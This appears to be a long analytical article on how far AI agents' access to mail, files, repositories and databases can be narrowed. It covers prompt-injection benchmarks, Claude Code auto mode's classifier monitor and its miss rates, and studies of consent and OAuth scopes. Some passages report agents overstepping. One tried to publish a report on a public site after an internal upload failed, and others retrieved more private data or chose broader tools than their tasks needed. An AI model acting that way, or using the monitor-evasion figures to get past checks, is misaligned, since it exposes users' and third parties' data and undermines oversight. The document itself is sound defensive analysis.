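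An outside test gives higher rates. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds attacks modelled on real ones to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with five attempts per case. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.0% against the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. The margins of error for Astra and Fable are about four points, too wide to rank one above the other. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in showing that models remain vulnerable.

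Opus 5 also scored 10.0% on PromptArmor's test, but on Gray Swan's, only 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against it. That gap is far larger than most gaps between rival models on either test, so a company can't assume that its own agents will face any one published rate.

### How a small failure rate accumulates

The earlier example of a filter that misses 1% of hidden instructions assumed that every attempt has the same chance p of success, and that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

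1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On the Gray Swan test, a single attack attempt against Opus 5 has a 0.2% chance of success. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 3% chance of at least one success after 15 attempts, 33% after 200 and 86% after 1,000.

Measurements over repeated attempts can test the independence assumption. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the Gray Swan results for two models, and VentureBeat gives figures for an older model operating a graphical interface without added safeguards.

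| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The measured rates rise with the number of attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the test scenarios differ in difficulty. If a model always failed in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, an attacker's chance of success would be 2% after one attempt and still 2% after a thousand.

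Attackers who learn from each attempt can do better than the formula suggests. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that single prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.7% of the time, while whole conversations succeeded 24.7% of the time. The conversations averaged about five prompts, and five independent attempts at 2.7% each would have only a 13% chance of at least one success. However, the testers wrote to the models directly, while an attacker who hides an instruction in an email may never find out how the assistant responded.

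If 1,000 employees' assistants each read one hostile message, and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, the company should expect two successful attacks on average, whether or not the assistants' failures are independent.

### Automatic review of risky actions

A second model can check what the agent tries to do. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains its two layers.

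The first layer scans whatever a tool returns before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the software adds a warning to keep to what the user asked for.

The second layer is a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each risky action before it happens. It sees the user's messages and the agent's requested actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes the tool results, which could contain hostile text. The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, then gives anything flagged a slower review with written reasoning. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

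Auto mode lets the agent read files without going through the classifier, and mainly checks what the agent changes or sends out. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next. A narrow grant to the internal drive would not necessarily have prevented a leak, since the agent could still reach the public site.

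Anthropic has published several error rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied one set of attacks, and the last row comes from an experiment with paid software testers.

| What the classifier judged | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees | 0.4% blocked needlessly |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
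| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% missed |
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% missed |

The 17% is based on only about nine misses, but it comes from real work, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. The classifier may miss far more when requests are ambiguous. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which an early version missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

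Two layers of defense can work better than either alone. VentureBeat reported in May that attempts to hijack a browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 3.7% without safeguards and zero with them, across 129 scenarios.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models already succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could show little about what auto mode adds. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model. OpenAI's comparable review feature cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Heaton (2026),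 in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that a security researcher later achieved success rates of roughly 60–80% against auto mode in a small sample.

### Asking a person

People seldom refuse when an agent asks for permission, even though human approval seems the most cautious check. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

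Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers is better evidence. While each tester worked on a coding task, the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than employees would be, because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose.

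People examine some decisions more closely than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users read plans. In the late delivery example, a single question about which mailboxes and folders the assistant intends to search might get more attention than a separate prompt for each.

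### Watching how a token is used

None of the checks described so far stops a thief who uses a stolen token without going through the agent. A review at installation can't catch this either, because the app was trustworthy when the administrator approved it. Material Security draws this lesson from the Salesloft Drift thefts in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. It argues that companies need continuous monitoring rather than fewer connections.

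Its monitoring software records each connected app's requests and compares them with the app's usual behaviour. A sudden rise in the amount of data, a request for an unusual kind of record or activity at an odd hour raises the app's risk score. The score also reflects the vendor's reputation, the app's scopes and how much the connected account can access. The software can revoke a token immediately when the score is high, or send a doubtful case to a person if the company depends on the app.

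Material Security sells this software but does not report how often it catches thefts. Its survey found that 80% of security leaders considered unmanaged OAuth grants a critical or significant risk, yet 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor them at scale and 33% relied on manual work such as spreadsheets. Most companies that allow broad access today therefore lack the check that is supposed to make it safe.

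Suspicious activity has to be detected quickly to prevent a leak. Cloudflare's intruder copied the case text in about three minutes, so only an alert on the earlier, exploratory queries would have left time for a person to act. Such activity can be hard to tell from normal use, as Microsoft's investigators found.

### The chance of a leak and its size

Supporters of narrower permissions reply that a check lowers the chance of a leak, while a permission limits its size. Drolet puts it simply: the damage is proportional to what an agent can touch. If q is the chance that an attack succeeds within a year, and at most one does, the expected loss satisfies

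E[L] ≤ q × V(D(G) ∪ I(G))

The mailbox assistant's full grant is worth up to $550,000 to an attacker, and the formula gave a 33% chance (q) for 200 attempts, so the expected loss is at most about $181,000. With the narrow grant and a tool that opens web pages, it falls to about $63,000. If the company instead keeps the full grant and finds a check that lets through a tenth as many attempts, q falls to 3.9% and the expected loss to about $22,000. The better check gives the lower expected loss in this example, but the worst-case loss is still $550,000, compared with $190,000 under the narrow grant.

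A company that can't survive the worst case has good reason to prefer the smaller grant, even if its average loss is higher. The smaller grant's limit is also easier to verify, because an administrator can look up whether a token includes Mail.Send, whereas the failure rate of Opus 5 was 0.2% or 10% depending on who designed the test. But the limit works only while people stay within it, and the employee with the free chatbot went around it.

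The two sides recommend many of the same things. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised people to run the agent in isolated environments even with the classifier on, and the company has since added prohibitions on sending data out, which users can't override within auto mode. Material Security's risk score includes an account's reach. Drolet wants continuous monitoring as well as least privilege. None of them defends a permission that no task will use, but they differ over permissions that are useful now and then, such as access to a shared mailbox that the assistant needs twice a year.

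A direct comparison would give similar teams the same agents for several months, some with narrow grants and some with broad grants and checks. Researchers would run the same injection attacks and simulated token thefts against both groups. They would count the tasks completed, the connections employees made without approval, and the value of everything each attack reached, including accounts opened with passwords the attack found. The deciding measurement would be the loss per completed task, on average and in the worst case. Injection benchmarks measure only how often attacks succeed, so they give an estimate of q but not of the loss when one does.

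## How much unneeded access connected agents hold

Both sides would remove a permission that no task will ever use. Narrowing access at connection therefore helps most if agents hold many such permissions and the people who connect agents will remove them.

Researchers can list the permissions an agent holds and sometimes those it uses over a period, but they can't directly measure which ones it needs. A usage log can identify unused permissions, but the agent may still need some of them for rare tasks. For example, an assistant that prepares the accounts every March seems to hold unneeded access for the rest of the year.

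A count of unused permissions is also a poor measure of how much removing them would reduce the possible loss. Suppose the mailbox assistant uses only two of its 14 scopes, Mail.Read and offline_access. Removing the other 12 (86%) would cut the largest possible loss in the worked example by only 65%, because the remaining 35% comes from reading the employee's own mail.

### Apps for Microsoft 365

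Longo and colleagues compared the permissions that Microsoft 365 apps request with the apps' descriptions. In September 2025 they found 8,232 add-ins in Microsoft's marketplace, which publishes descriptions but not full permissions. To see the permissions, they set up a test organisation and wrote software to install the add-ins there, but this worked for only 432. They added apps from two other Microsoft stores and 285 from their own university. After removing duplicates and doubtful matches, they had 1,069 apps with both a usable description and a list of permissions.

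Each app requested between one and 32 permissions. Almost 40% of the AI translation apps requested only one, while others with similar functions requested 10 to 20. Some apps may request more because they have extra features, but the gap suggests that many developers could request fewer.

The researchers sorted the apps into 24 groups by description and used three statistical methods to look for unusual permissions within each group. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%. A flagged app doesn't necessarily have too much access. One, which draws organisation charts, seemed to have too little, and others stood out because they used permissions limited to a single team or chat, which few developers choose. The methods also miss any excess that a whole group shares. Two notification tools could read Teams conversations for no obvious reason, but neither looked unusual because many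 of their competitors could too.

The researchers then examined eight flagged apps by hand. Vacation Tracker, which manages time off, could change every employee's calendar. Officely, a desk-booking tool, could delete any chat message in the organisation. The project management app monday.com could change the methods every employee uses to log in. According to the paper's summary, six of the eight apps have permissions that seem excessive or hard to justify, but its descriptions of the individual apps support that judgement for only four.

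Longo and colleagues write that many apps request access across a whole organisation, but they give examples rather than a total. They also did not observe which permissions the apps used. Their study shows that seriously excessive access exists, including in a well-known product, but not how common it is.

Unneeded access is easier to measure in software with a fixed job. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs such as testing new code) in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Agents on GitHub can also have unneeded access. One common type of access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

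### What the code of MCP servers can do

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the source code of 2,562 MCP servers for calls to sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%) and system functions, such as those that start another program, in 1,237 (48%). About 613 cases, which overlap with these, involved files, and 25 involved direct use of memory.

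These figures describe what the code does, not what permissions anyone granted. A server that fetches weather forecasts has to use the network, so its network calls don't indicate unneeded access. The figures can also miss unneeded access, since a server that never touches a local file may still hold a token for an entire mailbox. They are more useful for servers that run on the user's own computer, because those servers often run with few restrictions and no consent screen lists the files they can open or the programs they can start.

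System functions appear to be more common in popular servers than in unpopular ones. Figures from Li and colleagues suggest that these functions appear in 45% of the least popular servers and in 91% of the 47 servers with between 1,001 and 10,000 GitHub stars. Li and colleagues conclude instead that less popular servers contain riskier code, because they treat the figures as counts of calls and attribute 1,837 calls to servers with no more than ten stars. But their totals for all levels of popularity add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so the figures appear to count servers. Popularity therefore isn't a reliable sign that a server does less on the user's machine.

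### Figures from companies that sell access controls

Much of the data on agents at work comes from companies that sell products to control them. Two Help Net Security articles cover such companies' reports: *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* covers a 2026 report by Nudge Security, and *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* covers one by Arrakis Security. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) describes a survey by the password manager company 1Password. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), produced with the security company Cyera, measures how people use business software, which matters when an agent works through an employee's account.

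| Company | Sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge Security | Records of the software its customers use | Agents often run with the access of the employee who created them |
| Arrakis Security | Thousands of its customers' agents, over 12 weeks | 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days |
| 1Password | 1,000 IT, security and software staff at US firms with at least 250 employees | Agents reach unapproved data at 41% of organisations |
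| Oso and Cyera | 2.4 million users and 3.6 billion permissions, over 90 days | Users exercised less than 4% of their permissions |

All four companies benefit if readers worry about excess access. The three that used customer records also studied organisations that had already bought a security product. Those organisations may have more agents than most, or may manage them better.

Some platforms give an agent its own account, but Nudge Security found that agents often use their creator's OAuth grant or access key. The finding is plausible because the company's software can see how its customers' agents connect. The report establishes that the practice is common but gives no percentage.

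The Arrakis figure depends on the cut-off for inactivity. An agent that compiles a quarterly report would count as inactive for about a third of the time, even if the company still needs it. A 180-day cut-off avoids that problem, and 44% of the agents had not run in that time. An agent can't follow a hidden instruction while it is inactive, so the main danger is that someone steals its credentials. Of all the agents Arrakis examined, 19% had keys or tokens in their settings that never expired. Inactive agents can also start again, and outsiders could trigger about a quarter of them through a web address that didn't verify who was calling.

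1Password's survey records what employees believe, and many must have been guessing, since 71% reported gaps in their view of which agents were using credentials. The company also reports that agents reach about twice as much data as they are approved to reach. This figure appears to compare how many respondents chose each type of data when asked what agents are allowed to access and what they can access, so it doesn't measure the volume of data. Developers gave more direct evidence by describing their own habits, and 40% of them said they give agents access that continues after a task ends. 1Password published the survey on the same day it launched a product that limits agents' access to a single task, according to SiliconANGLE's *1Password aims to cut standing access risks for AI agents* (2026).

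Oso's sample is by far the largest, but its headline figure hides some excess access and exaggerates some. Oso counts a permission as one kind of action on one kind of item, so someone who can view 500 sales records and opens one has used that permission in full. This hides excess. The 90-day window exaggerates it, because it misses yearly tasks. Oso also reports that users opened only 9% of the sensitive data available to them, and that 31% of users could change or delete such data.

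An agent that signs in as the employee inherits all of this unused access. An agent with delegated OAuth permissions inherits only the part that its scopes cover. If its scopes only allow it to read files, it can't delete customer records, even if the employee's account can.

### Agents that use more access than a task needs

Agents also use access that their tasks don't require. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on requests in eight areas involving private data. Every model retrieved significantly more than the request authorised. The best predictor of the excess was how specific the request was. The excess also grew with the number of tools available, but less than proportionally, so removing half of an agent's tools would probably prevent less than half of the excess.

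*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Parkinson et al., 2026) gave eleven models a choice between a tool with enough access and a more powerful one across 544 scenarios. Six models chose the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time, and newer models may do better still. Many of the agents switched to broader tools after a narrow one failed, even when the narrow one would have been enough.

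This makes usage logs a poor guide to need. Suppose an administrator reviews the mailbox assistant after three months and removes every permission it hasn't used. If the assistant once searched a shared mailbox for something that was in the employee's own mailbox, the administrator will keep the shared mailbox permission even though the assistant never needed it. In the earlier notation, U can include permissions that are not in N.

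### Why unneeded access lasts

Consent screens often offer no way to accept only part of a request. The best evidence of how much unneeded access results comes from ordinary Google accounts. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, asked 214 people to install a browser extension that read the list of apps with access to their accounts. Of the 143 who had approved at least one app that did more than sign them in, 61% thought at least one permission was unnecessary and 52% wanted to change what at least one app could access. Google's settings page let them remove an app entirely but not take away individual permissions.

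Developers have little reason to shorten the list of permissions they request if users must accept all of it. In *Exploring Privacy Implications in OAuth Deployments*, Morkonda, van Oorschot and Chiasson (2021) examined popular websites that let people log in with Google, Facebook, Apple or LinkedIn. The same site often asked for different data depending on which company's login the user chose. A site that works with less data from one login probably doesn't need all the extra data it requests through another.

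After approval, refresh tokens can maintain access without any action from the user, who has to remember that the access exists in order to remove it. In the Google study, apps had held access for 285 days on average, and 80% of people rarely or never reviewed them. Almost half didn't know that at least one of their apps had access to their account data. Some had deleted an app from their phone and assumed this ended its access.

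Neglect alone can produce high rates of dormant access. If people use a connection for an average time u and the grant lasts for an average time d, and they keep making new connections at a steady rate, the share of grants not in use is

1 − u/d

If employees use each new tool for a month but its access lasts a year, about 92% of the company's grants will be dormant at any moment, even if every grant was reasonable when the employee approved it. For 76% to be dormant, grants need only last about four times as long as people use the tools.

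A company may also have nobody responsible for removing grants. Tal Baron, chief executive of Arrakis, says forgotten agents keep their access because "in most companies nobody owns it". An employee who builds an agent may leave or move to another team, and Nudge Security notes that the agent's access may stay the same when its creator changes roles.

Borrowed accounts make such agents harder to find, because the logs record everything the agent does under the employee's name. A January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that more than two-thirds of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The survey had only 228 respondents, and Aembit, which sells identity controls for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. But the problem follows from the design, because the service receives the same identity from an agent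 and an employee who use the same credential.

### What phone users did when Android asked them

Android gives a longer record of how people respond to permission requests. Its early versions listed an app's permissions during installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know the permissions existed.

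A fifth of the laboratory group could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions. But cancelling meant giving up the whole app, even if they objected to only one permission.

Android 6.0 moved requests for the more sensitive permissions to the moment when an app first needs them. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people for six weeks under this system and asked about their decisions as they made them. Participants accepted 84% of requests. Refusal rates ranged from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone, and depended largely on whether the person expected the app to need that permission. Participants were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted, and may have granted the other 10% reluctantly.

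In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and also identified unexpected requests as a factor in people's decisions. Asking at first use helps because the user can see what the app is doing. A microphone request makes sense just after someone presses a record button, but looks odd when they open a calculator.

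The two systems aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study measured attention and the later one measured refusals. But the later system let people refuse one permission without cancelling the installation, and they refused about one request in six. That is reasonable evidence that people will narrow access when the choice is separate, timely and easy.

The improvement lasts only until the user's first answer. As *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) explains, Android applied that answer whenever the same app asked for the same permission again. Someone who let an app use their location to find a nearby shop might also have let it do so for advertising. Asking every time has a different drawback, as Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) warn in *Android Permissions Remystified*, because people who see too many harmless requests may start approving all of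 them.

Much of this should carry over to agents. The consent screen for a mailbox resembles the old Android list, and MCP's step-up authorization resembles the later system and, like it, keeps earlier approvals. An employee who only wants summaries would probably hesitate if the assistant asked for permission to send mail.

But an agent's requests are harder to judge than a phone app's. A phone app may ask for access just after the user presses a record button, whereas an assistant may ask to open a shared mailbox halfway through a task, for a reason that depends on messages the employee hasn't read. The stakes also differ because a work mailbox contains other people's data. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of prompts, compared with 84% on phones, but they also see far more prompts, so the difference may reflect habit as much as trust. The phone studies are therefore better evidence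 about the first approval of a connection than about repeated approvals during an agent's work.

### Approval by users and by administrators

Felt and colleagues found that a fifth of their laboratory participants knew about permission warnings and understood them reasonably well. They suggested that this minority could protect everyone else by writing app reviews. A company can do this more directly by requiring an administrator who understands permissions to approve each app. According to Longo and colleagues, Microsoft changed its baseline security settings in mid-2025 so that employees could no longer install new third-party apps without an administrator's approval. At Vercel, a rule like this would have required an administrator to approve the employee's "Allow All" grant.

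An administrator can compare a request with company policy, ask the vendor why it needs a permission, and refuse an app that duplicates one the company already has. Employees can't easily do any of this. Some people in the Google study approved apps because they wrongly assumed that Google had vetted the apps or partnered with their makers.

Administrators also often lack information. Longo and colleagues tried to install the same Wikipedia app through Word, Teams and Microsoft's marketplace, and only Teams showed anything about the app's permissions. In 1Password's survey, a third of IT and security staff had no idea how many agents and other software accounts their company used. Like employees, administrators may also have to grant every permission an app requests or none. At the Italian university, every app had its default permissions.

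A mistake by an administrator can also affect more people, because administrators approve organisation-wide permissions like Vacation Tracker's access to every calendar. Slow approval can also drive employees to unapproved tools.

None of these studies compares the permissions of user-approved apps with those of administrator-approved apps. Administrators are most likely to do better than users at rejecting whole apps and removing old ones, since neither requires finer control over permissions.

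Removing old access doesn't require a person to judge each case. In the Google study, about nine in ten people were willing to reapprove their apps at least once a year. A company could go further and end any agent's access after 180 days without a run. Among Arrakis's customers, that rule would have cut off 44% of enabled agents. Some of those agents might have had a yearly job, and any owners they had would have had to reconnect them.

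## How narrow a permission a service lets its users grant

An administrator narrowing an agent's access can only choose among the permissions the service offers. If a job needs one email thread and the smallest permission covers a whole mailbox, even a careful administrator who approves the job gives the agent access to more email than it needs. The amount of excess access varies widely between services.

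| Service | Job | Narrowest grant that allows it | What else the grant exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Summarise an old thread | gmail.readonly | Every other message, and the mailbox settings |
| Google Drive | Update one spreadsheet | drive.file, with that spreadsheet selected | The power to delete it |
| SharePoint (Microsoft) | Read one contract | Files.SelectedOperations.Selected, with the "read" role on that file | Nothing beyond the file |
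| Teams (Microsoft) | Summarise one channel | ChannelMessage.Read.Group for one team | The team's other channels |
| GitHub | Review one project's code | A token that can read one repository | Every public repository |
| PostgreSQL database | Answer questions about open support tickets | A role with a rule that shows only open tickets | Any secrets customers typed into those tickets |

### Gmail

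Google lists 14 scopes for Gmail. They separate reading, sending, labelling and changing settings, but none limits an app to one label, one sender or one date range. An agent that needs the text of a single message usually has to request permission to read all of the user's messages.

The narrower gmail.metadata scope shows an app the labels and headers of messages but not their text, which is enough to count unanswered mail or see who wrote. This hides the reset links and pasted passwords that could open the user's other accounts, although the app can still see login codes that some services put in the subject line. Another option is an add-on, a small program that runs inside Gmail and can use scopes that cover only the message the user has open. An assistant built this way could summarise that message, but it couldn't search the mailbox or work overnight.

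Many companies would like an agent to draft replies and a person to send them. In Gmail, every scope that lets an app manage drafts also lets it send mail, so the AI vendor's software has to enforce the person's approval. In Outlook, the Mail.ReadWrite permission lets an app manage drafts, but the app also needs Mail.Send to send them.

Google pushes developers towards narrower scopes. According to *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, Google's reviewers may recommend a narrower scope, and they reject scopes requested for features that the developer hasn't built yet. An app that stores data from the broadest scopes on its servers must also pass a security assessment, which gives its developer a reason to ask for less. But an agent that reads mail through IMAP, an older protocol that many mail programs use, must request full access, including permission to delete mail permanently.

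A connector may also leave out a narrow scope that the service offers. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a forum thread about the automation tool n8n, users report that n8n's built-in Gmail login also requests permission to change and send mail, and fails if they decline. They advise setting up a custom credential that lists only the read-only scope, but few office workers would know how to do this.

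### Choosing files in Google Drive and Microsoft 365

Google Drive's drive.file scope limits an app to the files it created and the files the user opened with it. Users usually select the files they want to open in the Google Picker, a dialog similar to an ordinary program's "File Open" window. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because selecting a file both identifies it and grants access to it.

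Google's drive.file permission is broader than it looks in some ways. Google describes it as permission to see, edit, create and delete the files used with the app, and there is no read-only version. An app can also keep reading and modifying files the user picked earlier, so after a year an assistant might be able to change a large part of an employee's working documents.

A web app can show users Google's file picker while holding permission to read their entire drive, so the dialog doesn't prove that the app is limited to the selected files. On desktop and mobile, Google requires apps that use the picker to request drive.file and no other scope.

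File selection works well when the user knows which file the job needs. In the late delivery example, though, an assistant with drive.file could not have searched for the contract, so the employee would have had to find it.

Microsoft 365 offers read-only access to a single file, but it takes more work to set up. An administrator first approves one of the "Selected" scopes for the app, which doesn't give the app access to anything by itself. Someone with sufficient authority then assigns the app a role, such as read or write, on a particular site, list, folder or file. The app also needs a token that contains the scope. An administrator can remove the role assignment to end access to one item, or revoke the scope to end access to every item the app could reach through it.

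A grant on a container covers everything inside it. *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) explains that access to a folder includes all its files. A salary table that someone saves there next month is therefore exposed too. A grant on a site also covers its child sites, according to michev.info, a blog about Microsoft 365.

The administrator makes these assignments through requests to Microsoft's programming interface, not on the consent screen the employee sees. Assigning access to a site requires permission to control every site in the organisation, so attackers have reason to target the tool that narrows agents' access. Each file or folder with its own assignment also counts towards a limit on unique permissions, which matters to a company that wants to select thousands of files individually.

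Neither company's per-file scope expires when the task is done. Microsoft's preview permission *Files.ReadWrite.Selected* comes closer. According to its entry in an online catalogue of Microsoft's permissions, access lasts for several hours after the user selects a file. However, it works only for file handlers, which are programs that open particular types of file from within Office 365, and developers aren't supposed to use it for general requests.

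Microsoft Teams supports consent for a single team or chat, so someone who owns two teams can let an app into one and keep it out of the other. Separate permissions cover a team's messages, meeting recordings and transcripts, but each applies to every channel in the team. The permission to read channel messages is available only as an application permission, which the app can use when nobody is signed in.

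Few Microsoft Teams apps seem to request permissions limited to a single team or chat. Longo and colleagues found about 2,800 apps in the Teams catalogue, of which 347 listed at least one such permission. The rest may not need team or chat data, or may not disclose what they request, so the figure is weak evidence that developers choose broader permissions instead.

### GitHub repositories and database rows

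GitHub lets users create fine-grained access tokens, which fit a coding agent's work much better than Gmail's scopes fit an assistant's. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the user picks the repositories, sets read or write access separately for each kind of data, and chooses when the token expires. A link that fills in these settings can make the token last 1 to 366 days or never expire, and the usual default is 30 days. An organisation can require its own approval before the token can access anything private.

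A token limited to one repository still exposes everything in that repository, including any password a developer once saved in the code. It also gives read access to every public repository on GitHub. That access doesn't endanger private data by itself, but it means an agent with the narrowest possible token can still read text written by strangers, which is one part of the lethal trifecta.

GitHub's narrow tokens don't work for some jobs. One token can't cover several organisations, and users can't use one to reach a client's repositories as an outside contractor or to contribute to a public project they don't belong to. For these jobs GitHub still offers classic tokens, which open every repository the user owns or can access in any organisation. An agent that has to work on two clients' code may therefore get access to hundreds of repositories when it needs only a couple, even if its user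 wanted a narrow grant.

Databases allow the finest limits of all, because the company that runs one can write the rule itself. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an administrator creates a role for the agent and attaches conditions that each row must meet. To show an agent only open support tickets, the administrator could write:

CREATE POLICY open_only ON tickets FOR SELECT TO support_agent USING (status = 'open');

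Once the table's owner turns on row-level security, the database applies the condition to every query from that role, so a hijacked agent that asks for closed tickets will get none. PostgreSQL also allows separate conditions for the rows a role can see and the rows it can change. For example, an agent could read every open ticket but edit only those assigned to it.

Administrators with the highest privileges always bypass the rules, as do roles with a special exemption, and a table's owner normally does too. The Supabase attack succeeded because the agent used an exempt role. It is safer to give the agent a new role that owns nothing. CedarDB has similar rules, and its *Reference* notes that ordinary roles can't access a table that has row-level security but no policies, so forgetting to add a policy blocks the agent instead of exposing the data.

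A condition can only use facts that the database records. It can select open tickets or one customer's orders, but not tickets that contain no passwords, unless something has already labelled them. The problem is worse for mail, because most of what makes a message sensitive is in its text.

### OAuthHub's filter on the user's device

*OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) covers 62 apps from Google's marketplace, 50 of which (81%) were judged to request more data than their functions needed. Two researchers independently worked out each app's needs from its description. They then checked 11 randomly chosen apps more closely, reading the code of three and watching the others run. They couldn't see what the closed-source apps did on their servers.

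They attribute much of the excess to coarse scopes, and the mail apps in their sample support this. Uber looks for flight confirmations so it can offer rides, WellyBox looks for receipts, and TripIt looks for travel bookings. All three request access to every message because Gmail offers no narrower scope that allows searching.

Other apps in the sample apparently could have requested a narrower scope. Notability, which backs up a user's notes to Google Drive, requests permission to see, edit and delete every file there, although the drive.file scope covers files that an app creates. Google warns that developers whose apps use a file picker sometimes request the broad scope by mistake. Doodle retrieves full calendar entries to show when people are available, although Google Calendar has a scope for free and busy times. The study doesn't count how many of the 50 apps had no narrower scope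 available and how many had one but didn't use it.

OAuthHub is the researchers' remedy for the first group. It is a browser extension or phone app that stands between the service and the outside app. For Uber, it would work as follows:

1. Uber's developer writes a manifest, a short list of the processing steps that produce the data Uber needs.
2. The user sees those steps and a preview of the result, and approves them.
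3. The hub on the user's device fetches mail with its own Google token, keeps the messages that look like flight confirmations and extracts the dates.
4. It sends Uber only the dates.

The hub's filter works without any changes by Google, whereas Rich Authorization Requests work only if the service supports them. A thief who broke into the app's servers would find the dates the app had already received, but no token for the mailbox. The filter can also stop instructions hidden in a message, because a hub that passes on only a date leaves out the stranger's text. It wouldn't stop them if the manifest allowed whole messages through.

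The researchers had 18 computer science students write manifests, then ran the manifests on 500 of the researchers' own emails, along with calendar entries and form responses. The filters held back 96% of the emails and 97% of the calendar entries. In a survey of 100 people, 42.5% said they were unlikely to approve Zoom's access to their calendar with Google's standard request, compared with 12.0% with the filtered one. Those answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that developers could gain users by requesting less.

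The hub works only while the device is online. Li and colleagues found that this rarely matters, because most apps need data when the user installs them, when the user does something or on a schedule that allows for delay. In a wider sample of 218 apps, six needed data when other people acted, including a tool that tests a colleague's code while the owner's laptop is closed. Adoption is a larger obstacle, because users have to install the hub and developers, who may profit from the extra data, have to add it as a login option.

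OAuthHub suits an agent with one fixed job, such as collecting receipts, much better than a general assistant. Most apps in the study need the same kind of data every time. Uber always needs flight dates, for example, so a developer can write the filter once. The mailbox assistant needs a supplier thread on Monday and newsletters on Tuesday, and any manifest broad enough for both would let through most of the mailbox.

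### A filtering proxy or a separate account

A company can run a similar filter on its own server, like the proxy that Millstone and colleagues built. It keeps working when employees' laptops are closed, and one administrator can set its rules for everyone. It could, for example, withhold messages that contain login links, which no Gmail scope can do, but it would have to recognise those links reliably.

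The proxy needs access to everything it filters, so it may hold broad tokens for hundreds of employees in one place, as Drift did. With OAuthHub, an attacker has to break into each person's device. Li and colleagues also considered running OAuthHub in the cloud. A sealed environment on a server could keep raw data from the app's developer, but it would need more computing power. A hub on a server the user rents would always be available, but most people couldn't set one up.

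The third approach is to give the agent its own account and share only what it needs with that account. The service's ordinary sharing rules then limit what the agent can reach, and a broad scope does little harm because the account contains little. A reply in *Can I restrict Google Drive API permissions to access only one specific*, a thread on a developers' forum, recommends this for Google Drive, which has no scope for a single folder. The user creates a folder and shares it with the app's account.

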